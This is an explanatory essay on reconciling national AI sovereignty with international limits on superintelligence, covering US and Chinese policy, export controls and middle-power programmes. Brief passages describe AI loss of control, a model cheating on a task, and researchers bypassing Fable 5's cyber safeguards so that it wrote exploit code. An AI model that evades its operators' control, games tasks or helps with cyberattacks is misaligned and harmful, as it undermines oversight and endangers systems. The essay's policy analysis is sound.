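# Whether national AI sovereignty can be reconciled with international cooperation on superintelligence

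## What do "AI sovereignty" and "superintelligence" mean?

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to decide how people and companies build, supply and use artificial intelligence (AI) on its territory. Brazil, Canada, India, South Korea and the European Union all pursue some version of it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. It is still hypothetical at the end of 2026. The question for international politics is whether states that insist on running their own AI policy can also agree on common limits to the most powerful AI. The answer depends a good deal on what people mean by the two terms, which they use loosely.

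### Four senses of sovereignty

In law, sovereignty usually means a state's supreme authority within its territory and its legal independence from other states. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001) identified at least four meanings of the word. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) apply his four meanings to AI in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*.

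International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. A state that has it can sign treaties as an equal, and any treaty it signs without coercion is compatible with that sovereignty. Yew and colleagues place AI alliances in this category, including the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore and Rwanda developed within a group of 108 small countries and presented at the United Nations in 2024. The playbook fits only loosely, and an AI treaty would be a clearer example, because countries don't need legal standing to write a playbook.

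Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. Suppose a French hospital stores the data for its AI tools with an American cloud company, and an American court orders the company to hand the data over. The court would then be exercising authority inside France without anyone crossing the border. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of legal reach among the security worries that drive governments towards AI sovereignty.

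Domestic sovereignty concerns who holds authority inside a state and whether they can exercise it effectively. Since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have claimed ownership and control of data about their peoples, disputing the federal government's claim to authority over it. Until this dispute is settled, it is unclear whose permission AI developers need to train on that data.

Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border. South Korea's data protection authority exercised it by investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for transferring Korean users' data overseas without the required safeguards.

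A state can have some of these and lack others. Krasner called sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". The eastern European states of the Cold War had full legal recognition while the Soviet Union shaped their internal politics. Members of the European Union used their legal sovereignty to make treaties creating a court with authority over them, which reduced their Westphalian sovereignty. Krasner observed in an earlier book, *Sovereignty*, that leaders have usually honoured legal recognition but have been much more flexible about keeping out external authority.

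Krasner also distinguished authority, the right to make a decision, from control, the ability to carry it out. Most talk of AI sovereignty is about control. Nobody disputes Portugal's right to build an AI model as good as the best American one, but Portugal would have trouble getting the means to do it.

### The AI stack

Those means come in layers, together called the AI stack. Tanner and colleagues ranked countries on each layer, using a slightly different division from the one below.

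1. Energy. Data centres need electricity in large amounts, and the hardware needs minerals. China ranks as a leader in these physical inputs, and they are the one layer where the United States does not.
2. Chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI processors and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.
3. Data centres. These house the chips and so supply compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. The United States has more of them than any other country.
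4. Cloud services. Most organisations rent compute over the internet, chiefly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.
5. Data. Models learn from text, images and records, and here no single state dominates: India ranks as a leader alongside the United States, China and the European Union.
6. Models. The strongest public frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers trail them by some months but make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
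7. Applications. American and Chinese companies lead in the products that people actually use, such as chatbots and coding tools, though South Korea also ranks among the leaders.

The ranking generously counts the European Union's members as leaders in every layer except computing hardware, although no European company has a model to match the American leaders. Even so, Tanner and colleagues conclude that owning the full stack is infeasible for almost any country, and they recommend "managed interdependence", in which a state maps its dependencies and spreads them over several partners. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both institutes that produced the study and benefit from advice to keep buying abroad, though both institutes say that donors have no influence on their findings. But the chip layer alone supports much of the study's conclusion. Even a government that builds its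 own data centre, powers it from its own grid and staffs it with its own citizens will probably fill it with processors from one factory network in Taiwan.

### Three readings of AI sovereignty

Hardly any government or company can own everything, so each has to choose what it most wants to secure. The term "AI sovereignty" covers three different aims.

The first is capability, a state's ability to build and run AI itself. One example is Nvidia's definition, which Srivastava and Bullock (2024) quote in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* as a nation's ability to "produce artificial intelligence using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". The list omits chips, so a country can meet the definition while relying on Nvidia's. Yew and colleagues worry about this kind of problem, since companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, models and "AI factories" to governments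 and decide for themselves what "sovereign" covers.

A second aim is independence from foreign suppliers. A French government commission warned in 2024 that weak control of AI technology amounts to "a one-way dependence on other countries". Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare the position to that of an air force that buys its aircraft abroad: however good the aircraft, the buyer relies on a foreign partner for the supply chain. They propose two rough measures, both running from 0 to 1:

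- compute under the state's own control, divided by all the compute it draws on;
- the state's own frontier models, divided by all the frontier models available to it, counted separately for each generation of models.

A state that uses 10 units of compute, 4 of them its own, scores 0.4 on the first measure. A poor state with one small data centre and no foreign supply scores 1, the maximum. A government that cut off all foreign AI would raise its score but weaken itself. Because the fractions measure independence but not strength, Clancy and Naugle track a state's total AI power separately.

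The third aim is human control, meaning people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. People disagree about whether sovereignty requires it. The argument that it does is that officials who cannot stop an AI system no longer decide how AI works on their territory, whoever built it.

A government can gain a fair amount of independence but little capability by downloading an open-weight model from a foreign company and running it in a state-owned data centre. The company cannot switch the model off or read what civil servants type into it. But the government's engineers could not have trained the model, though they can adapt it, and when a better one comes out they can use it only if the company releases that one too. The chips will also wear out, and the replacements come from abroad.

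Moving a model to domestic servers does not change what it learned in training. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contrary to Seoul's position, and it would have given the same answer from a server in Seoul. That answer spurred Korean efforts to build national models.

Human control is another separate matter. If the staff in that data centre can check what the model does, correct it and shut it down, they have human control over a foreign product. They have much less if they have built it into the tax system and nobody dares to turn it off, even though the state owns the building. A country could also own every layer of the stack, train its own frontier model, and still find that the model does not do what its operators want.

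### Superintelligence and loss of control

That last possibility matters most for superintelligence. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) notes that AI developers define the term in slightly different ways but typically mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The definition here requires both breadth and a large margin over humans. A chess program that beats every human player is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. A system that slightly outperformed the average office worker at everything would not qualify either, because its margin would be too small.

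AI in late 2026 does not fully pass either test, though it has come a long way towards both. Models have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. When they work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps without a person guiding each one, they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they still fail at plenty of work that a competent employee could do. Some politicians already allow that the threshold may be near. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said in December 2026 that Congress should reserve the word "superintelligence" for a frontier model that is "close to" the threshold or past it.

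Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. If a model cheats on a task but its operators notice and retrain it, they have kept control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI) or of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. This is one executive's judgement about systems nobody has built, and a thousandfold gap is an extreme case. But his company is trying to build very capable AI, and he has no obvious commercial reason to call the result uncontrollable.

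### The American term "Super Intelligence"

Recent American documents use the same word to mean artificial intelligence. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). A week later he signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

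In Trump's executive order, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever American law already counts as AI: roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. This includes email spam filters. The law firm Wiley advised clients that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording until they are amended (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). Stanciuc reported that Trump had also given his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress (*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

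Usage has been inconsistent since. Giella found a State Department web page that announces a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but "AI" appears four times further down. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". But China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to the new term, so the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September is officially a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. In official American texts from September 2026 onwards, the phrase therefore usually means AI in general, and a promise to discuss "Super Intelligence" need not involve superintelligence. Below, "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI, and superintelligence keeps its older sense.

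### The apparent conflict

Restraint means deliberately not developing AI beyond some level, either alone or by agreement. Joint restraint on superintelligence would need common limits on every state able to build it, and a way for each to check on the others. Governments usually take sovereignty to mean freedom from such limits. When Washington and Beijing announced their dialogue, Kratsios wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On its face, a state must choose between sovereignty and joint restraint.

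## How do the United States and China use the idea of AI sovereignty?

The strongest AI models come from American and Chinese companies, so an international limit on superintelligence would achieve little without both governments. Both say they support other countries' sovereignty over AI. The United States wants those countries to own and use the best technology, which it considers American, and to reject any global regulator. China wants every country to govern AI in its own way while the United Nations (UN) works out common rules.

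### The American position

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) is the fullest American statement on AI sovereignty. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, spoke in New Delhi in February at the fourth in a series of international AI summits that began in England in 2023. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He argued that the AI stack is too complex for any country to realistically make all of it alone, and that a government that insists on trying will fall behind. In his view, governments should buy the best components now and let their own companies develop theirs at the same time. He said American firms would build the infrastructure and hand it over ("They build it; it's yours").

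In the other half of the speech, Kratsios said that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. He thinks AI policy has to be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and that international efforts are either symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also thinks that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He gave nuclear power as a warning, since he believes the world abandoned it for decades out of fear. At the same summit, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS. The agency inspects nuclear sites.

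Trump took the same position as Kratsios at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Ten days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Altman had publicly supported him, but Trump did not change his position. He likened people who fear that AI will kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

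But Trump does not object to government power over AI as such. Roytburg also described a post in which Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and claimed that his administration already had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The administration had used some of that power against Anthropic, stalling the release of one of its models. Trump and Kratsios reject authority from outside the country, which in Krasner's terms is a defence of Westphalian sovereignty. That position is consistent with supporting firm domestic control of AI.

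### The American AI Exports Program

The United States backs its offer of sovereignty with a sales programme. Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed in July 2025, told the Department of Commerce to promote American AI abroad as complete packages. The department's International Trade Administration set out the rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

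Companies form a consortium and propose a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications. An American company must lead the consortium. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and Americans should normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. The rules are looser for open-weight models. A French one could qualify if an American company installed and supported it, but a Chinese one could not. Consortia may not include companies from "countries of concern", a legal list that includes China.

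If the Commerce Department approves a package, it goes on a "menu" that American diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. Sellers may also get introductions, quicker reviews of their export licences and referrals to federal lenders. The rules don't guarantee any of this help, or the licence itself. A foreign ministry could therefore choose a package from the menu and still have to wait for Washington's permission to receive the chips.

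Companies had submitted 78 applications by July (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026). By then the scheme had become the American "SI" Exports Program, after Trump changed his vocabulary. A second phase opened on 30 November and lets companies apply for single deals without offering all five layers (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

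The National Champions Initiative, which Kratsios announced in New Delhi, addresses the worry that a country buying a full American stack may never develop its own AI companies. Under the initiative, the Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in packages for those countries, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios promised that no country would have to choose between completing its stack and developing domestic AI.

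The rules that Commerce published two months later are stricter than the promise. A foreign company may be the main hardware supplier or provide the model only in "exceptional cases", only in packages for its home country, and only if the Secretary of Commerce finds that this advances the American national interest. An Indian developer could supply the model for a package sold in India, but for a package sold in Kenya it would be limited to lesser roles, such as labelling data or providing an application. The rules therefore offer national champions help at home, but no help in becoming exporters that might compete with American ones.

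Supporters of the programme openly present it as a way to advance American interests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) urges the United States to become the world's default AI supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* welcomes the chance for the government to "leverage its market dominance" for economic and security ends. Others doubt that it will achieve these aims. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

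### Does buying the American stack bring control or dependence?

A buyer does gain some real control. It can keep its data in the country, adapt a model to its own languages and decide which ministries may use the model and for what. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), accepts this. But it points out that the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud services still come from the United States or remain under American control, even when the data center is in the buyer's capital.

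Under a deal with Qatar dated 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to the country through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies run. If Qatar used all of these chips and no others, and they were equally powerful, it would score about 0.33 on Clancy and Naugle's measure of independence, which is the share of compute under the state's own control. Even this score overstates Qatar's control, because the deal sets conditions on who may enter the sites, who may use the chips remotely and what checks QAI must make on its customers, and American officials will monitor compliance.

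Still, Qatar agreed to those conditions, and it will have far more compute than it could get alone. A country that accepts a supplier's terms exercises its legal sovereignty, much as it does when it signs a treaty. The case is harder when the supplier changes the terms after the sale.

In November 2026, on the same day that the United States named the 33 consortia, the Commerce Department announced a rule on AI chips in foreign data centres. The rule took effect three days later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing controls by renting computers in third countries. Chinese companies cannot freely import the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in, say, Malaysia.

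According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a 2022 design, and is tiny compared with the numbers in the Qatari deal.

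The requirement still applies after the chips have left America. For example, a Malaysian company that bought 5,000 H100s for local customers would need Washington's permission to rent 1,000 of them to a firm in Shanghai, although neither company is American and the chips would stay where they are. Later owners who had no part in the original purchase need permission too. Data centres that already served customers like the Shanghai firm have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An owner who did not comply could keep using its existing chips but might not be able to replace them.

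The rule is harsher on some of the countries that say they want AI sovereignty. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences for advanced AI chips, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will divert them. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sale. So an American cloud company can put chips in a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one can. Whatever the security case for the rule, it pushes Brazil towards renting chips from foreign companies instead of owning them.

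The United States has a legitimate reason to care where its chips end up, and its present system restricts most countries less than the one it replaced. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes how the Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 capped the number of American chips that most of the world could import. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally removes most of it. The new restrictions may barely affect a country that does not want to serve Chinese customers and is not one of the five.

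Frazier also gives a reason to prefer some dependence. He argues that an AI arms race would become more likely if everyone pursued "strong" AI sovereignty, in which every part of the stack is domestic, rather than a "weak" kind in which trusted allies hold some of it. Kratsios is in effect offering the weak kind. His claim that full self-sufficiency is unrealistic also matches what Tanner and colleagues found. But they advised spreading dependencies over several partners, and a package with all five layers from one country concentrates them. Buyers can partly avoid this because the programme lets them take only the layers they want.

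Open-weight models would reduce buyers' dependence on the United States at one layer. CNAS (2026) recommended that the export programme offer American open-weight models as a "sovereignty-compatible option", because buyers can use them without continuing access to American servers. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* says that a 2026 American order, although narrow in its wording, showed foreign governments that American providers can shut off the AI they supply.

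Buying the American stack gives a state a good deal of control over how AI is used on its territory, but leaves it dependent on Washington for supply and for permission to serve certain customers. This is sovereignty under Kratsios's definition, which concerns owning and using technology, but it falls short if sovereignty means independence from foreign suppliers.

US policy is also in some tension with Kratsios's objection to global governance. He said that America would work with local technology and would not impose global standards. Yet Trump's order, as quoted by CyberScoop, aims to ensure that American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". A Malaysian data centre that must ask Washington which customers it may serve is already under a form of international AI governance in which it has no vote.

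### The Chinese position

China's government emphasizes sovereignty in its AI proposals. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, holds that all states have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It opposes using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and unilateral measures that keep countries from developing AI, a fairly clear reference to American chip controls. On safety, it calls for testing according to the level of risk and for AI that always remains under human control.

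China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai in July 2025, turned these principles into a list of projects, such as sharing infrastructure and helping poorer countries build their skills. Its stated principles include respect for national sovereignty. The plan supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum that Kratsios accused of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

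China's version of AI sovereignty is mostly compatible with support for world governance because of how the UN works. The UN charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are not binding, and treaties bind only the states that join them. The Security Council can impose binding decisions, but China has a veto there. A UN-centred order therefore gives China a say over common rules with very little risk that others will force a rule on it. It also appeals to the many countries outside American-led groups, which value a forum where their votes count as much as America's, even if it decides slowly.

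Premier Li Qiang went further at the Shanghai conference in 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. The proposal is somewhat at odds with China's emphasis on the UN, since a new body on Chinese soil would probably give China more influence than any UN agency does.

At the New Delhi summit, the leader of the Chinese delegation, Vice Minister Chen Jiachang, stressed the 2023 initiative, cooperation on governance and the benefits of open-source AI, but did not mention the new organisation, according to IAPS. The delegation was smaller and made fewer announcements than the one China had sent to the previous summit in Paris. IAPS suggests this was because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. China's low profile at this one summit is weak evidence that it had lost interest.

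### The draft export controls

China also controls AI exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The list is still a draft, but according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026), companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

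A bank in Jakarta could keep using a Chinese chatbot over the internet, but a Chinese company might need Beijing's approval to install a restricted model in the bank's own data centre. The controls would therefore fall on the arrangement that gives the bank more independence. The treatment of open-source models greatly reduces the effect of the controls, since many customers choose Chinese AI because they can download it.

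These controls are difficult to reconcile with China's opposition to barriers in AI, though the conflict is smaller than it appears. In its 2023 initiative, China opposed measures that obstruct other countries' development, and it can argue that licensing a few sensitive technologies does not have that effect. The United States makes much the same argument about its own rules.

### Does China accept any limit on its own frontier models?

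China's support for multilateral governance would matter most for superintelligence if China were also willing to restrain its own developers, but so far there is little sign that it is. Neither the initiative nor the action plan limits how capable a model may become or gives outsiders a right to inspect Chinese laboratories. Both leave testing and risk management largely to developers and national governments.

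China had a chance to go further in September 2026, when the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Roytburg reported that the United States and China both stayed out. This was consistent with what Kratsios and Trump had said, but it was more awkward for China, which had been calling for global governance for three years. China may have objected to the wording or to the mainly European list of signatories, and it might still sign a different text. But if it was keen on binding limits, it could have said so then.

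China regulates AI strictly at home. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, which produces text or images, govern what services may show the public and require security assessments for influential ones. But the rules do not apply to organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so they would not cover a laboratory that trained a much more powerful system for its own research. The October draft would not limit that laboratory's work either, because export controls restrict who else may have a technology and leave its developer free to improve it.

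China's reluctance is easier to understand given that it trails the United States in AI. A freeze at today's level would lock in the American lead, and a cap on compute might look to Beijing like another form of American chip controls. A ceiling somewhat above what anyone has built would not lock in the American lead, because Chinese developers could still catch up before they reached it. It would also fit the principle that all states have equal rights to develop AI, so long as it applied equally to the United States.

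China repeated its demand that AI remain "always under human control" in its account of Xi's talks with Trump in November 2026, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Taken literally, this would forbid any state, including China, from building a superintelligence that nobody could stop. But Beijing has proposed no test for compliance, so each government can decide for itself whether its own systems meet the demand.

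## What do states without leading AI companies want from sovereignty?

Most governments that talk about AI sovereignty have no AI company that can match the American and Chinese leaders. Some of them, such as Canada, India and South Korea, still have considerable economic or diplomatic influence, and commentators often call these states middle powers. They cannot expect to own the whole AI stack. They mostly want to keep using good AI, earn some of the money it makes, and have a fallback if a foreign supplier or its government cuts them off.

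### Motives

Tanner and colleagues find four arguments behind national AI programmes. The first is security, because a government that uses AI to balance its power grid or dispatch ambulances does not want a foreign state to be able to read the data or stop the service. The second is economic, since a country that rents all its AI sends much of the profit abroad and may lose its engineers too. Third, governments want models suited to their languages, laws and customs. Fourth, they want influence over international rules, and a state with an AI industry has more to bargain with.

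These aims require different technology. A government that wants a chatbot to work well in Telugu needs good Telugu data and a modest model, which it can adapt from a foreign open-weight one. geopolitique.eu's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) argues that most countries need this kind of AI because its value lies in the products people use, so local data and off-the-shelf tools from a shared open stack matter more than enormous computing power. That seems right for a tax helpline but less convincing for defence. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, says the most capable models already work in drones and cyber security, and a country defending its networks with last year's model may lose to an attacker with this year's.

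The European Union, for example, depends on outside suppliers for more than four-fifths of its technology and about 70% of its cloud services, according to official figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The same article cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. European politicians had long worried that the US government might use this position against them, and in June 2026 it did so for 18 days.

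### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

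Washington's order did not bar lawful permanent residents (green card holders) from using the models, though many accounts say it limited access to US citizens. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order used a legal definition of "foreign" that leaves out these residents. A German engineer in Texas with a green card could have kept her access if Anthropic had been able to distinguish her from users the order barred. A German colleague on a temporary work visa would have lost access.

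The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models it had tested, so others can check the claim more easily.

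The legal basis was novel. The Commerce Department sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The letter cited two provisions:

- a regulation on military-intelligence users from a list of countries that includes Russia and China;
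- a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The regulation doesn't fit the order well, because the order applied to foreigners from every country. More basically, it is unclear whether anyone exports anything when a person in Madrid asks Fable 5 a question. American rules treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export if it "releases" the technology, for example by handing over source code. Someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

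The department could reply that a rival who collects enough answers can train its own model on them (distillation), so access gradually transfers the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this hard to reconcile with how the same rules treat ordinary software. They do not count sharing the runnable version of a program with a foreigner in America as an export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. One company sued the government along these lines on 23 June.

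A week after that lawsuit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, but foreign partners waited longer.

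Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the terms. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. It promised the American government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for government tests. Users in every country got the stricter filter, though only the American government negotiated it. British users lost the model along with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards before the launch.

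The direct damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it, although Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals had lost access. Foreign governments were alarmed by how easily access could be cut off. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

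Several European leaders objected more to discrimination against US partners than to the export controls themselves. The European Commission agreed that the new models raised serious security concerns, but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, called for cooperation on frontier AI and said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). At the G7 summit in Évian a few days after the order, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in frontier models, but criticised their response as strictly nationalist (SecurityWeek).

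These leaders asked for both more sovereignty and more cooperation, and did not seem to find this contradictory. Others mainly wanted more sovereignty. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

### The "N-2 problem"

In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) use the Anthropic episode to illustrate what they call the N-2 problem. Of the world's N states, only the United States and China can come close to owning the whole AI stack. The other N-2, which include 191 of the 193 UN members, depend on one or both of them, and either power can exploit that dependence with little or no warning.

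The name comes from an older idea about money. The world financial system is built on the dollar, so every country except the United States, or N-1 countries, depends on another country's currency. García-Herrero and Dutta think AI dependence is worse for three reasons. First, AI reaches further into daily government than currency does, from hospitals to defence. Second, a country can switch currencies in its trade contracts fairly cheaply but cannot quickly rebuild the chips, cloud services and models that its courts and tax offices run on. Third, the chance to build alternatives may last only a few years, because governments and companies are choosing their suppliers and standards now.

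The argument about switching costs is strong for chips and clouds but weaker for models. A company that lost Fable 5 on that Friday evening could use an older Anthropic model or a competitor's. But moving a tax authority's records out of an American cloud might take years, and only a handful of firms can replace an Nvidia processor.

The two leaders do not own everything they need either. American companies rely on factories in Taiwan and on minerals that China refines. In 2025, China used its hold over minerals to restrict exports of rare earths and demand licences even for foreign goods containing traces of Chinese material. The N-2 claim is perhaps better put as saying that the United States and China can each hurt the other badly enough to make it hesitate, while a country such as Portugal cannot do this to either.

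García-Herrero and Dutta propose that states other than the United States and China rely mainly on laws, standards and access to their markets, backed by a small amount of shared compute. This compute would run essential services and test models during a disruption. It would not make any state independent, but it would give governments time to negotiate rather than accept whatever terms they are offered.

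They then compared seven economies on production and governance, and found that few apart from the United States and China are strong in both. The European Union and India do well on governance and poorly on production. Taiwan makes the world's best chips but has little influence over the rules. They therefore argue for a coalition in which each member supplies what it is good at. Such a coalition could still fail if, for example, Taiwan decided that its security depended more on the United States than on the European Union.

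### Four national programmes

Governments were already spending on AI sovereignty before June 2026. Their budgets are hard to compare because they cover different periods and some include private money.

| Programme | Budget | Results |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A target of €422 billion ($490 billion) in total investment over ten years | Draft laws published in June 2026, with the financing still unsettled at the time |
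| South Korea | About ₩10 trillion ($7 billion) for AI in 2026 | Several large models from Korean companies |
| India | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years from 2024 | More than 38,000 AI processors for subsidised rent, and large models from the start-up Sarvam in February 2026 |
| Canada | C$2 billion (about $1.5 billion) for compute, announced in 2024 | Up to C$240 million for the AI company Cohere to secure data-centre capacity |

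The European figure is much larger than the others, but most of it is an ambition. The Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package nine days before the order to Anthropic. It proposed to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years but had not said where the money would come from. Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard under the proposal, leaving the rest open to all suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for a European AI stack, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. Even the full €422 billion, spread over a decade, would be less than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026.

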